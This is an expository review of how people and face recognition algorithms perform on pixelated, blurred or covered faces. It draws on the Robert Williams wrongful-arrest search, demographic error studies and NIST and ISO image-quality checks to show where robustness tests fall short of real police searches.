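Bindemann, Attard and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching*, directly measured how much worse people match pixelated faces than clear ones. They took 160 pairs from the Glasgow test and turned one face in each into a mosaic 20, 14 or 8 squares wide. Each of the 20 students saw each pair in only one version. The versions rotated among the students so that every pair contributed equally to every condition.

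With clear pictures, the students were right on 90% of mated pairs and 85% of non-mated pairs. At 20 squares, these rates fell to 66% and about 60%. At 8 squares, the rate fell to 48% for mated pairs but stayed near 60% for non-mated pairs. The eyes are a little under half a face width apart, so 20 squares correspond to roughly 9 pixels between the eyes. At that size, the students' accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower than with clear pictures, while the accuracy of Knoche's ArcFace model, tested on different pairs, dropped by 3 or 4 points.

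The students lost some accuracy because the edges of the mosaic squares are false detail. In a second experiment, Bindemann and colleagues showed the 20-square pairs at a quarter of their size on the screen. Accuracy rose by 13 points on mated pairs and 12 on non-mated ones, although the smaller display added no information about the face. In a third experiment, shrinking only the mosaic face was enough to produce the benefit. The faces in the mugshot test had no such edges, so shrinking them on the screen might help less.

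Expertise helps most when the picture is good. In *The Effect of Image Quality and Forensic Expertise in Facial Image Comparisons* (2015), Norell, Läthén and colleagues asked 17 forensic experts and 50 students to compare 30 pairs of pictures, each made up of a studio portrait and a surveillance picture. The experts made fewer errors overall. According to Merino and colleagues, the experts' accuracy fell from 94–99% on the best surveillance pictures to 45–54% on the worst. Unlike the students, the experts also gave more cautious answers when the picture was poor.

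### Familiar faces

People's reputation for recognising faces in poor pictures comes from faces they know. Bindemann and colleagues cite a 2001 study by Lander, Bruce and Hill in which people identified about half of a set of famous faces only 10 pixels wide. This result is much better than a 50% score on a matching test, because someone who guesses would get half the pairs right but would almost never name the right celebrity.

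In *Face Recognition in Poor-Quality Video* (1999), Burton, Wilson and colleagues showed the same footage to people who knew the faces and people who didn't. The footage came from a cheap security camera at the entrance to Glasgow University's psychology department. Participants watched clips of 10 lecturers, then looked at good photographs of 20 lecturers and rated how sure they were that each had appeared in the clips.

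Twenty psychology students who had taken classes with all the lecturers were very accurate at telling the lecturers they had seen from those they hadn't. Twenty students from other departments could barely tell the two apart. Twenty police officers, with an average of 13.5 years of service, did no better than the students from other departments.

The psychology students might have recognised a lecturer's walk or coat, so Burton and colleagues ran a second experiment with 25 students who knew the people in the clips. The researchers covered the head with a black rectangle, covered the body, or replaced the moving picture with seven stills to hide the walk. Hiding the body or the walk lowered recognition slightly, but hiding the head lowered it drastically. The students had therefore mostly used the face, even in footage this poor.

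The first experiment tested memory as well as perception, which made it harder for people who had never seen the lecturers before. But strangers' faces are hard to match even when nobody has to remember them. In related work that the paper describes, people tried to find the person in a high-quality video still among ten good photographs shown beside it. They were wrong about 25% of the time, even when the pose was the same.

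Sinha, Balas and colleagues (2006), in a review of human face recognition written for computer scientists, conclude that the better people know a face, the better they can recognise it in a poor picture. This is probably because they have seen the face in many lights, poses and moods, and can tell which differences between two pictures matter. Someone comparing pictures of strangers has only those pictures to go on, and can easily think that two pictures of the same person show different people because the lighting has changed.

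There is some evidence that having several pictures of a stranger makes the face easier to recognise. *Enhancing CCTV* (Ritchie, Kramer and colleagues, 2016), a conference abstract, reports that averaging several pixelated pictures of the same person into one image made up for the accuracy people had lost to pixelation. Averaging also improved the results of a commercial face recognition app.

Jarudi and Sinha (2003), in *Relative Contributions of Internal and External Features to Face Recognition*, found that the eyes, nose and mouth matter more for recognising familiar faces in sharp pictures, while the hair and outline matter more as resolution falls. Merino and colleagues suggest that a similar shift explains why, at small sizes, their participants did better on pairs showing different people than on pairs showing the same person. A difference in hairline or ears can still show that two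 men are different people when their eyes are too blurred to compare. Relying on hair would lead to mistakes, however, when a man has changed his hair between pictures.

### Eyes and eyebrows

People, like networks, rely on the eye region to recognise faces, but researchers disagree about which part of it matters most. In *The role of eyebrows in face recognition*, Sadr, Jarudi and Sinha (2003) edited photographs of familiar faces and found that removing the eyebrows harmed recognition more than removing the eyes. If that applies to sunglasses, a small pair that leaves the eyebrows visible should harm recognition much less than a large pair that covers them.

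*The role of eyebrows in identifying faces with sunglasses* (Or, Ang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people recognise faces they have only just learned. Participants studied 21 faces, then saw 42 for about a third of a second each and tried to pick out the ones they had studied. Sunglasses at either stage made them less accurate, and leaving the eyebrows visible did not significantly help. People who had studied faces in large sunglasses did worse when the test faces wore small ones, so a mismatch between the two pictures can harm people's recognition as well as a network's.

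The results don't necessarily conflict. A face without eyebrows looks like a different, rather strange face, whereas sunglasses obviously hide part of the face. The first study also used familiar faces, whose eyebrows people may remember more exactly. The 2026 study has so far appeared only as a conference abstract without effect sizes, so visible eyebrows could still provide a small benefit.

### Sunglasses and masks

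In *The effect of face masks and sunglasses on identity and expression recognition*, Noyes, Davis and colleagues (2021) tested people with pairs of photographs. One face in each pair was uncovered, and the other was uncovered, in real sunglasses or in a real mask. The study tested three groups of 102 people: a general sample, people with average ability who had taken face tests before, and *super-recognisers*, who score exceptionally high on such tests. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

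| Faces and viewers | Uncovered | Sunglasses | Mask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strangers, general sample | 81.5 | 78.5 | 73.7 |
| Strangers, practised group | 85.2 | 78.8 | 75.7 |
| Strangers, super-recognisers | 91.7 | 86.5 | 86.5 |
| Celebrities, all groups | 93.7 | 92.0 | 90.2 |

Averaged over the three groups, sunglasses lowered accuracy on strangers by about 5 points and masks by 7.5. For the general sample, the 3-point drop with sunglasses was too small to rule out chance. Sunglasses lowered accuracy about as much for super-recognisers as for the practised group. But super-recognisers started higher, so they did slightly better on covered faces than the practised group did on uncovered ones.

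For celebrity faces, only masks caused a statistically reliable drop in performance. The test probably understates the benefit of familiarity, because the two ordinary groups knew only 9 of the 12 celebrities on average. It was also short, with four pairs per person for each kind of covering.

Not every study has found that masks make faces harder to match than sunglasses do. In *Face masks versus sunglasses*, Bennetts, Johnson Humphrey and colleagues (2022) tested 135 people between June 2020 and July 2021 and found that both lowered matching accuracy by similar amounts.

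These losses are real but modest. They can't be compared directly with the drop in a network's similarity score caused by dark glasses, because a person's 5-point loss measures correct decisions, and a similarity score can fall without changing any decision. A fair comparison would test people and networks on the same pairs with the same measure.

### People and models on the same masked faces

Ritchie, Carragher and colleagues (2024), in *Face masks and fake masks*, compared real masks with masks drawn onto photographs. They collected photographs of 60 volunteers without a mask and in their own masks, and drew surgical masks on copies of the uncovered pictures. They then showed pairs of these pictures to 311 people, 136 of them super-recognisers, and ran four algorithms on them. Two of the algorithms were older models, FaceNet and ArcFace, and the other two were research systems from Imperial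 College London and the University of Surrey.

People were right on 89% of uncovered pairs, 83% of pairs with drawn masks and 81% of pairs with real ones. The two research systems made no errors on uncovered pairs. All four algorithms also did worse with real masks than with drawn ones. The real masks covered more of the face (48% compared with 39%), but people's accuracy on a pair was unrelated to the size of the mask.

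With a mask on one picture, all four algorithms leaned towards answering "different", while people in this test did not. Some of the algorithms' errors occurred because they used their developers' standard thresholds, which no longer suited the scores. Drawing a mask on the other picture as well helped the two research systems tell people apart, but the two older models then leaned strongly towards "same". Similarly, in other tests, a shared covering raised the scores for pairs of strangers.

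An experiment by Ritchie and colleagues with 79 other people suggests a further difference. They matched 69% of pairs correctly when both faces were uncovered, 62% with a close-fitting drawn mask, 61% with a loose one, and 60% when the lower half of the picture was cut off. The plain drawn masks therefore reduced people's accuracy no more than removing the lower half did, whereas a patch can also add misleading features to a network's embedding. This is the best support for the claim that covering a face is a smaller problem for people than for networks, although it concerns why errors happen, not how many.

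No comparable test exists for sunglasses among these studies, and the algorithms in the mask test are at least two years old.

### When people feel sure

Different kinds of damage are "slight" in different senses. Sunglasses and masks leave the rest of the picture sharp. People who know the face usually still recognise it, while people comparing strangers make somewhat more mistakes. How sure they feel is unknown, because Noyes and colleagues collected confidence ratings but left them out of the paper. Tiny faces look bad and are hard to match unless the viewer knows the person, but viewers still feel sure of their answers. The claim best fits the almost invisible patterns computed to fool a network.

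Confidence is most misleading when the picture is very poor. *Simulated viewing distance impairs the confidence–accuracy relationship for long, but not moderate distances* (2022) used blur to imitate seeing a face from farther away. Confidence predicted accuracy as well as before at moderate distances, but less well at long distances. In the mugshot test, certainty fell as the faces shrank, but much less than accuracy did.

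Even people skilled at recognising faces make mistakes. *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition* (2023) found that super-recognisers, trained forensic examiners and neural networks were about equally accurate overall. But super-recognisers answered quickly, tended to answer "same person" and were extremely confident when they misidentified someone. The examiners worked slowly, had no such bias and avoided misidentifications. Combining the judgements of different experts and networks gave better results than relying on one.

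It is not known whether that would also hold for real surveillance pictures. In *Demonstrating the Super-Recognizer advantage for law enforcement*, Ramon and Vowels (2026) tested 270 Berlin police officers on authentic police material. The 68 who had qualified as super-recognisers in laboratory tests did better as a group on all five tasks. But Ramon and Vowels note that nobody has yet investigated whether such people improve on what face recognition software achieves with authentic police images.

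## Poor surveillance images in police searches

In March 2019, the Michigan State Police used a still from a Detroit shop's security camera to search about 49 million photographs for a man who had stolen five watches there. The search led Detroit police to arrest Robert Williams, who had nothing to do with the theft. His lawsuit made the details public, so this real police search can be compared with the robustness tests.

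### How the search led to Robert Williams

Merino and colleagues reconstruct the search from an expert report that one of them, Michael King, wrote for the lawsuit:

1. The police had three stills from the video, all with "low pixel density". The quality rating was "poor", but they searched anyway.
2. The software ran two recognition algorithms, one from Rank One Computing, dating from about 2018, and one from NEC, dating from 2011. The gallery held current and expired Michigan licence and identity card photographs, as well as arrest photographs.
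3. Each algorithm returned 243 candidates. An expired licence photograph of Williams came ninth in the Rank One list. His current licence photograph was in neither list, and the NEC list had no picture of him at all.
4. An analyst, who seems to have relied more on the newer algorithm, chose Williams. The analyst noted the poor quality of the still but reported several features that it shared with his photograph.

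The picture of Williams ranked ninth out of 49 million, but this is weak evidence because every search has a ninth-placed candidate, whether or not the right person is in the gallery. If the gallery held no picture of the thief, all 486 entries in the two lists were wrong. The shared features are also weak evidence, because the software had already selected the faces most like the still.

The current licence photograph was missing from the list, which was a warning sign because both of Williams's pictures might have scored well if he had been the thief. But this didn't prove a mistake. The list held only 243 pictures, about one in 200,000 of those searched, and with a poor still even the right man's photographs can rank too low to be included.

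There is good evidence that the image in Williams's case was poor. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a civil rights group, represented him, and its *First Amended Complaint* (2023) describes a thief filmed from above and at a distance, in poor light, with a baseball cap hiding part of his face. Detroit's police chief at the time also called the image "blurry" at a public meeting.

The lawyers also allege later failures that had little to do with the picture. The state police sent their result with a notice that it was only a lead and not grounds for an arrest. They didn't include the similarity score or the other candidates, and Detroit police didn't ask for them. A detective then put Williams's current licence photograph in a set of six and showed it to a security contractor who had never seen the thief in person. She had watched the same footage, knew that face recognition had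 produced a match, and compared the six photographs with a still she had brought along. She picked Williams's photograph, which neither algorithm had placed in its top 243. The detective didn't mention any of these weaknesses when he requested a warrant.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 and held him for about 30 hours. According to the ACLU's case summary, *Williams v. City of Detroit*, his was the first publicly reported wrongful arrest caused by a false face recognition match. Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay him $300,000 and change its rules, as White (2024) reported for the Associated Press. Under the ACLU's *Final Order of Dismissal and Settlement Agreement* (2024), the city admitted no liability.

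Nobody knows what the search would have returned with a clear picture of the thief. It might have ranked him first if his photo was in the gallery, but otherwise it would have returned another list of lookalikes.

### Which steps the robustness tests cover

Most of the tests concern what the algorithm does with a damaged picture, which is only one step in an investigation.

| Step | In the Williams case | Closest tests | Main gap |
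|---|---|---|---|
| Accepting the still | Rated poor, used anyway | Tests of accuracy at each image size | They can inform a limit but don't show whether police respect it |
| Finding and aligning the face | Cap, shadow, face turned away | Detector and landmark tests | Many recognition tests align the clean picture first |
| Ranking the gallery | Ninth in one list, absent from the other | Searches with blurred, shrunken or covered probes | Galleries of thousands, usually with the right person included |
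| Choosing a candidate | Analyst picked the ninth | People matching small mugshots | Single pairs and untrained viewers |
| Checking the lead | Photo line-up with a non-eyewitness | None | Depends on police work |

One-to-one tests, such as the black eye band test and OODFace, give only indirect evidence about the ranking step, because they don't show who would rank first among 49 million pictures. They also rarely combine defects. Goswami and colleagues covered the forehead and eyebrows, the closest of their changes to a low cap, but left the rest of the picture sharp, whereas the thief's face was also small, dark and turned away.

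Human reviewers may not catch the algorithm's mistakes, since untrained people did no better than chance when the eyes were 10 pixels apart. The analyst in this case had more experience than those participants, but also had to consider 243 candidates in each list.

### Blurred and shrunken probes, by sex and race

Bhatta and colleagues (2023, revised 2024) tested the ranking step by searching galleries of clear MORPH mugshots with probe images they had blurred or shrunk. When they reduced the probes from 224 by 224 pixels to 28 by 28, an ArcFace model ranked the wrong person first in more than 10% of searches for women. At that size, the eyes are about 9 pixels apart if the faces were cropped in the usual way.

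AdaFace and MagFace showed the same pattern as ArcFace, although their training methods take image quality into account. The researchers had aligned every face beforehand, so the models didn't have to find a face in a 28-pixel picture. A state-wide gallery is also thousands of times larger than the test gallery and probably contains more lookalikes.

When probe images were badly damaged, sex made a much larger difference than race. This fits the smaller lead that Tian and colleagues later found for women.

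The small racial difference seems to conflict with the evidence that Williams's lawyers cite. In 2019, NIST found that false positive rates varied by up to a factor of 100 between people from different countries, with the highest rates for West African, East African and East Asian people. NIST used good photographs and no surveillance video in that test.

Both results can be right because they measure different errors. In this invented example, all scores in group B are 0.10 higher than in group A, and the threshold is 0.45.

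| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right person's score | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Best wrong person's score | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Right person's lead | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Result if the right person isn't in the gallery | nobody | a stranger |

A study of who ranks first would find no difference between the groups, since the lead is the same in both, but a test with a fixed threshold would find more false matches in group B. Bhatta and colleagues searched only for people who were in the gallery, so their result doesn't show that innocent people of different races face the same risk when the culprit isn't in it.

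### Synthetic faces with five kinds of damage

Cuellar, To and Mehrotra (2025), in *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images*, varied the contrast, brightness, motion blur, pose and resolution of computer-generated faces. Using generated faces let them change one property at a time and turn thousands of heads by a chosen amount. They also included searches for people who were missing from the gallery.

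The researchers generated 50,000 faces with the StyleGAN3 image generator and used another program, FairFace, to label each one by sex and race. For each of 256 runs, they drew a gallery of 167 faces, meant to resemble the US population, and 167 damaged probes. Of the people in the probes, 83 were in the gallery and 84 were not. An ArcFace model compared each probe with the whole gallery and returned every face above a fixed threshold.

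The system missed more people as image quality fell, especially with blur and low resolution. False positives, however, were most common near normal quality and became rarer when images were heavily degraded. The main exceptions were low contrast and excessive brightness, which could produce many false positives. The paper's discussion describes both kinds of error as increasing with degradation, which contradicts its results for false positives.

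Black people, and Black women in particular, tended to have higher false positive rates, while white men often had the lowest. These differences shrank as the images got worse. But the system missed Asian and Black women more often than other groups, and that gap widened as image quality fell. False positive rates can therefore be closer together on very poor images simply because the system accepts hardly any matches.

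The synthetic faces make the racial results less certain. Only about 5% of the usable faces were labelled Black. The generator was trained on web photographs, and the researchers used a setting that makes its faces less varied. If it produced Black faces that looked too much alike, that alone would raise false positives. Cuellar and colleagues acknowledge that the generator may produce a narrow range of faces.

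The size of the racial gap also differs from that in the 2023 study, but the two studies measured it differently. Bhatta and colleagues counted cases in which a wrong person outranked the right one. Cuellar and colleagues counted wrong people who scored above a threshold, so a general rise in one group's scores affects their count.

### Why worse pictures produced fewer false positives in one study

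The two studies agree that image damage lowers the right person's score, but they differ in how this affects the search results. A search without a threshold may put a stranger first, while one with a fixed threshold may return nobody.

A made-up example shows how the same scores can produce both patterns. Suppose the right person's scores and the highest scores for a wrong person vary independently and follow bell curves, with standard deviations of 0.10 and 0.05 respectively. The threshold is 0.50.

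| | Clear probe | Damaged probe |
|---|---|---|
| Right person's average score | 0.75 | 0.45 |
| Best wrong person's average score | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| Right person falls below the threshold | 0.6% | 69% |
| A stranger reaches the threshold | 16% | 2.3% |
| A stranger ranks first, with no threshold | 0.4% | 33% |

The values in the fourth row fall as the picture gets worse, as in the study by Cuellar and colleagues, while those in the last row rise, as in the study by Bhatta and colleagues. When the threshold is just above the strangers' scores, a small drop in those scores is enough to reduce false positives.

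Cuellar and colleagues chose a fixed threshold because they believe officers commonly review every candidate above a certain score. The Michigan search apparently worked differently. Two algorithms built years apart each returned exactly 243 candidates, which suggests that the list had a fixed length. A search like that returns the same number of candidates however poor the picture is, so the finding that false positives become rarer in poor pictures would not have protected Williams.

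The warning about good pictures is still useful for systems with a threshold. A clear probe image can raise a lookalike's score above the threshold, and the investigator then has no blur as a reason to doubt the match.

### Does face recognition beat fingerprints?

Cuellar and colleagues argue that face recognition remains far more accurate than many traditional forensic methods, even with the worst pictures and for the groups it serves worst. They conclude that it should be a useful investigative tool if its users validate and regulate it properly. They support the comparison with these error rates from other studies:

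| Method | Misses | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 0.37% | 1.01% |
| Fingerprints | 7.5% | 0.1% |
| Face recognition, good pictures | 0.06% | 0.0001% |

The face recognition rates come from NIST's verification tests, where an algorithm compares one pair of good pictures at a time. The false positive rate of one in a million is probably the level the testers chose when they set the threshold, rather than a measurement of how the system performs in use. At that rate, comparing one probe image with 49 million pictures of other people would produce about 49 false matches on average.

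The study's results don't support the claim about the worst pictures either. Cuellar and colleagues found that the highest false positive rate was about one twentieth of the highest miss rate. For the false positive rate to stay below the 0.1% listed for fingerprints, the highest miss rate would have to be under 2%. A miss rate that low isn't credible when the strongest reduction shrinks a picture to 1% of its original size. If the system missed half the people in the worst pictures, the same ratio would give a false positive rate of 2.5%, higher than the rate for firearms.

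They also seem to have calculated the false positive rate per comparison, because they counted correct rejections even in searches where the right person was present. The risk of a false match is higher over a whole search. If one comparison in a thousand produces a false match and the comparisons are independent, a search of 167 strangers produces at least one false match about 15% of the time.

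The researchers suggest that their experiment underestimates real accuracy because they made the system process pictures in which it couldn't find a face. But other parts of the design made the task easier. The gallery was tiny, and each probe had only one defect. The probe and gallery pictures of a person also apparently came from the same generated image, whereas police compare a surveillance still with a photograph taken at another time by another camera.

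The comparison is stronger for good pictures, and Cuellar and colleagues point out that the fingerprint and firearm studies have weaknesses of their own. But those studies measure an examiner's final judgement, whereas a face search produces candidates that a person still has to judge. The researchers agree that an algorithm's accuracy is not enough. They cite a police officer who pasted facial features from sharp photographs onto a poor picture of a suspect before searching with it.

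### Whether the person is in the gallery at all

When police search without a threshold, they need a way to tell when none of the candidates is right. In 2025, Bhatta and colleagues proposed a test based on how highly the search ranks other pictures of the top candidate, and they also tried it on blurred and shrunken probes. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements for African-American men, using three extra pictures of each top candidate; guessing would give 50%.

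| Face recognition model | Clear probe | Blurred | Shrunken |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaceNet | 93.5 | 70.0 | 54.1 |
| TransFace | 97.7 | 97.4 | 93.2 |
| AdaFace | 98.1 | 97.5 | 95.7 |

Shrinking the probe image made the test almost useless with FaceNet, because other pictures of the right person no longer ranked reliably near the top and a correct result looked much like a chance resemblance. With AdaFace and TransFace, most of the difference between correct results and chance resemblances remained. ArcFace fell between these two and FaceNet. The researchers found no large differences between the sexes or races in this task.

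At these rates, if police ran 1,000 searches with shrunken probes and 600 of the people were not in the gallery, the FaceNet version would wrongly report that about 276 of those 600 were there, and the AdaFace version about 26. These figures assume that the test is equally accurate for people who are in the gallery and people who are not.

Extra gallery pictures of a person improve accuracy up to a point. With one picture, the AdaFace version was right on 90.9% of clear probes and 89.7% of shrunken ones. Three pictures gave most of the possible improvement, and five raised accuracy on shrunken probes only to 97.0%. Many people have fewer than four pictures in a police or licence gallery.

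The test was also less accurate when the probe showed a face turned to the side. On CFP-FP, which includes such views, it was right in 88.7% of cases, compared with 85.3% for a simple threshold on the similarity score. On LFW, the figures were 97.1% and 94.2%. These results don't cover faces that are both turned and low-resolution, which are common in surveillance stills.

Williams had at least two pictures in the Michigan gallery, and the gap between their ranks is the kind of sign the test uses. But the test was designed for the first-ranked candidate, and Williams ranked ninth. Ranks also depend heavily on gallery size. A picture ranked 244th among 49 million could easily rank first among 10,000, so a version of the test trained on a small gallery could give wrong results with ranks from a state-wide one.

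### Later wrongful arrests

In a summary of the Detroit settlement, the ACLU (2024) attributes the arrests of Williams and others in the city partly to searches based on security footage or other poor images, and partly to officers fixating on the person the search returned. More is known about the image in some later cases than in others.

The clearest recent allegation of a poor image comes from Robert Dillon, a Florida man whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child out of a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. His lawyers sued in June 2026, and the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed in July, alleges that an officer photographed a computer screen showing the security video and that the sheriff's office searched with those photographs or similar ones. The suspect's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. Photographing the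 screen could have added glare and distorted the colours of footage that was already poor.

A sergeant told the investigator that the search had found a "93% match", which was a similarity score and not a probability. The lawyers say the investigator didn't learn how many other candidates the search returned or what they scored.

Other evidence suggested that Dillon was not the suspect. He lived more than 300 miles from the restaurant, but its manager had described the suspect as a regular customer. Licence plate readers hadn't recorded either of his vehicles in the county around that date. Dillon also told the investigator he had a scar from his hairline to his nose. According to his lawyers, the investigator left all this out of the warrant application. Prosecutors later dropped the charges.

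The manager had picked Dillon from six photographs and said she was completely sure. His lawyers explain that such a line-up can repeat the software's mistake. The search selects a person because he looks like the culprit, and police then choose five others who look like that person. Even if he is innocent, he probably resembles the culprit more than the other five do, so a witness who picks the closest face will probably pick him. The line-up therefore isn't independent evidence, even if the witness is honest and confident.

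CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* describes Dillon's arrest as one of more than a dozen in recent years. The ACLU counted 15 known US cases by July 2026, more than half of which involved misleading photo line-ups. The true number is probably higher, because some arrests take years to become public. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams, an Oklahoma resident, in June 2021 at the request of Maryland police, but her case wasn't publicly reported until April 2026. An error rate can't be calculated from these counts because nobody knows how many searches police ran.

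Cuellar and colleagues cite an Innocence Project count of at least seven confirmed misidentifications, six of them involving Black people. That is a serious disparity, but the count can't show how much of it comes from the algorithms. The disparity could also reflect whom the police search for, whose pictures are in the gallery, and how officers check their leads.

For several recent cases, public accounts describe failures in the investigation but not the quality of the picture:

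- Jacksonville's sheriff's office had Jalil Richardson brought from North Carolina over a car theft and held him for nearly three months, according to the ACLU. Prosecutors dropped the charges in May 2026.
- Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, reported on another man arrested by the same office. The case cost him $45,000, and a court separated him from his daughter for a time. Payne links his arrest to faulty use of face recognition and a lack of investigative rigour.
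- Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he hadn't been at the bank.

On 6 November 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's lawsuit, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which draws on a Reuters report. The judge wrote that the constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". He also found that qualified immunity, a rule that often shields officials from such lawsuits, doesn't protect the detective at this stage. The detective denies wrongdoing, and the court has not yet decided whether he is liable.

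The ruling concerns the lack of other evidence, which would be a problem even if the picture were sharp. A model policy from the Kentucky Justice and Public Safety Cabinet likewise treats every search result as a lead that can't justify an arrest by itself. Under either standard, police may search with a very poor image, as long as they find independent evidence before arresting anyone.

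## Rules for refusing a poor image

The Michigan police searched with a still rated "poor" for quality. Such a rating has no effect unless the operator also has a rule about which pictures to refuse.

Robustness tests can supply a rule for refusing images. The operator decides what share of mated comparisons the system may miss, then finds the smallest face size that keeps misses within that limit. Based on Knoche's LFW results, an operator who tolerates 10% misses would have to refuse faces 14 pixels wide with the ordinary ArcFace model, but could accept them with the version given extra training on small faces.

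A limit found this way holds for only one model, one threshold and one defect. A picture can also pass the limit for each defect and still fail because of two defects together, as with glasses and blur in the study by Tian and colleagues.

The software also has to measure each defect without a clean version of the picture for comparison. Since 2022, NIST has tested how well it does this.

### What the defect detectors measure

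In the test, called Specific Image Defect Detection (SIDD), NIST runs developers' software on pictures the developers have never seen. The plan for the test, NIST's *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Quality Assessment* (2024), requires that a defect affect recognition, be measurable from the picture and have a numerical definition. NIST also prefers defects that somebody could fix quickly during capture. Sunglasses qualify, but a poor signal-to-noise ratio does not. Five of the measures bear on small and covered faces:

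- **Eye distance** is the number of pixels between the eye centres. For a head turned to the side, the software should estimate the frontal distance. One method divides the measured distance by the cosine of the angle, so 46 pixels at 55 degrees become 80.
- **Resolution** is a value from 0 to 1 for how much fine detail the face shows, whatever caused the loss.
- **Sunglasses** is a value from 0 to 1 that should rise with the darkness of the lenses.
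- **Open eyes** is the gap between the eyelids, taken from the narrower eye and divided by the distance from the eyes to the chin.
- **Face occlusion** is the covered share of the area between the eyebrows and the chin. Masks, hands, hair and sunglasses count, but beards and clear lenses without reflections do not. The forehead lies outside this area, so a cap that stops above the eyebrows adds nothing.

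The table gives results from the October 2023 release of *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 11* (Yang, Grother and colleagues, 2023). A rank correlation of −1 means the software put the pictures in exactly the right order.

| Measure | Pictures | Score used | Best | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye distance, smaller pictures | 40 | median error | 2.0 pixels | 9.5 pixels |
| Eye distance, larger pictures | 39 | median error | 11.3 pixels | 20.4 pixels |
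| Resolution | 8,000 | rank correlation with added blur | −0.86 | −0.01 |
| Sunglasses | 40 | rank correlation with transparency of lenses | −0.82 | −0.75 |
| Open eyes | 107 | median error, as a share of eye distance | 0.02 | 0.85 |
| Face occlusion | 30 | median error, as a share of the face | 0.07 | 0.32 |

Some of the worst results may come from different definitions of occlusion. Yang and colleagues suggest that a developer whose occlusion values are far off may be counting beards or spectacle frames as occlusion. The small test sets are a bigger limitation. A test with 30 or 40 pictures can't show whether a detector wrongly flags one face in a hundred, an error rate that matters at a busy border.

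These figures are three years old, and NIST has since tested software from more developers. In December 2023 it also retired the definitions used in the last two rows, under which it had divided the eye opening by the distance between the eyes and counted the forehead as part of the face.

### The minimum eye distance

Merino and colleagues cite forensic guidance that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes. Nothing in the tests suggests that recognition fails just below 64. The border webcam pictures in NIST's mask tests averaged 38 pixels between the eyes, and the best algorithms still missed only about 0.3% of travellers without masks.

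An experiment on storing a face in one kilobyte, small enough for a printed barcode, used even smaller images. Busch (2026), in *Face Image Quality and Demographic Variability*, reports that the best compression method, which reduced the face to 56 pixels, caused 6 false non-matches, compared with 4 for uncompressed faces of 112 pixels. The reported percentages imply about 40,000 mated comparisons. If the faces were cropped in the usual way, the eyes were about 18 pixels apart in the 56-pixel images. But the researchers made those images from larger photographs, and recognition has been far less accurate on surveillance faces of similar size.

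An enlarged picture can also pass a 64-pixel minimum for eye distance without containing much detail. NIST therefore measures resolution separately, noting that a small eye distance always means low resolution but a large one does not guarantee high resolution. Blur also makes eye distance harder to measure. When Yang and colleagues blurred mugshots, the software's eye-distance estimates drifted further from those for the sharp originals.

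A target of 64 pixels is reasonable for someone installing a camera. Used as a rule for refusing images, it would reject many faces that a current model can match and accept some that no model can match.

### One score or a list of defects

Quality software can return a single number for the whole picture or a separate value for each defect. A single number is convenient for setting a pass mark, choosing the best of several pictures or tracking the quality of a large collection, but a traveller can't tell from it what to change. In an example from Yang, software that measures separate defects finds a head turned by 20 degrees, a slightly open mouth, an uneven background and eyeglasses, and each finding leads to an instruction such as "remove eyeglasses".

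The international standard ISO/IEC 29794-5 defines a unified quality score and more than twenty separate checks, including whether the eyes are open, whether they are visible, whether anything covers the face, and how far apart the eyes are. ISO and IEC published the current edition in April 2025, replacing a technical report from 2010 (ISO/IEC, 2025). Another official entry for the standard lists it as due for revision.

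The standard converts each raw measurement into a score from 0 to 100. For face occlusion, the draft that NIST describes uses

score = 100 × (1 − covered share of the face)

If dark glasses cover a quarter of the area below the eyebrows, the face scores 75, which looks acceptable, but the separate check for visible eyes detects the problem. According to Biometix, whose documentation describes the same checks, the software marks out a zone around the eyes and measures how much of it is covered. Dark glasses would cover most or all of that zone.

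Anyone can run these checks with Open Source Face Image Quality (OFIQ), the standard's reference software. The German company secunet developed it for Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, and eu-LISA, the agency that runs the EU's large border databases, helps maintain it. OFIQ finds the face, locates 98 landmarks, aligns the picture and detects which parts of the face are covered before computing the scores.

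OFIQ's unified score comes from a MagFace network (Busch, 2026, *Face Image Sample Quality with OFIQ*). MagFace training ties the length of an embedding to how recognisable the face is, much as AdaFace uses length to estimate quality. The score is therefore closer to a prediction of whether a network will recognise the face than to a rating of how good the photograph looks.

Neither the standard nor OFIQ sets a minimum acceptable score. eu-LISA says the criteria depend on the application and that a separate technical report will recommend thresholds for each use. An operator who sets a threshold now should also record the software version, because an April 2025 update corrected several errors and one of secunet's developers advises against using earlier versions.

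### Testing a filter by discarding pictures

Testers judge a quality score by discarding the pictures it rates worst and measuring how far the false non-match rate falls among the rest. Yang illustrates this with eight mated comparisons. The last column, calculated from her numbers, gives the false non-match rate if the operator keeps the picture in that row and all those rated above it.

| Quality score | Similarity score | Matched? | Miss rate if this is the worst picture kept |
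|---|---|---|---|
| 97 | 0.97 | yes | 0% |
| 94 | 0.91 | yes | 0% |
| 74 | 0.60 | no | 33% |
| 68 | 0.85 | yes | 25% |
| 57 | 0.81 | yes | 20% |
| 32 | 0.72 | no | 33% |
| 29 | 0.90 | yes | 29% |
| 27 | 0.57 | no | 37.5% |

Discarding the worst picture lowers the miss rate from 37.5% to 29%. Discarding the next worst raises it to 33%, because that picture had matched easily despite its low quality score. The miss at quality 74 remains until the operator has discarded more than half the pictures. Quality scores can't predict every miss, since two pictures of the same person may also fail to match because the person has aged or the stored picture is poor.

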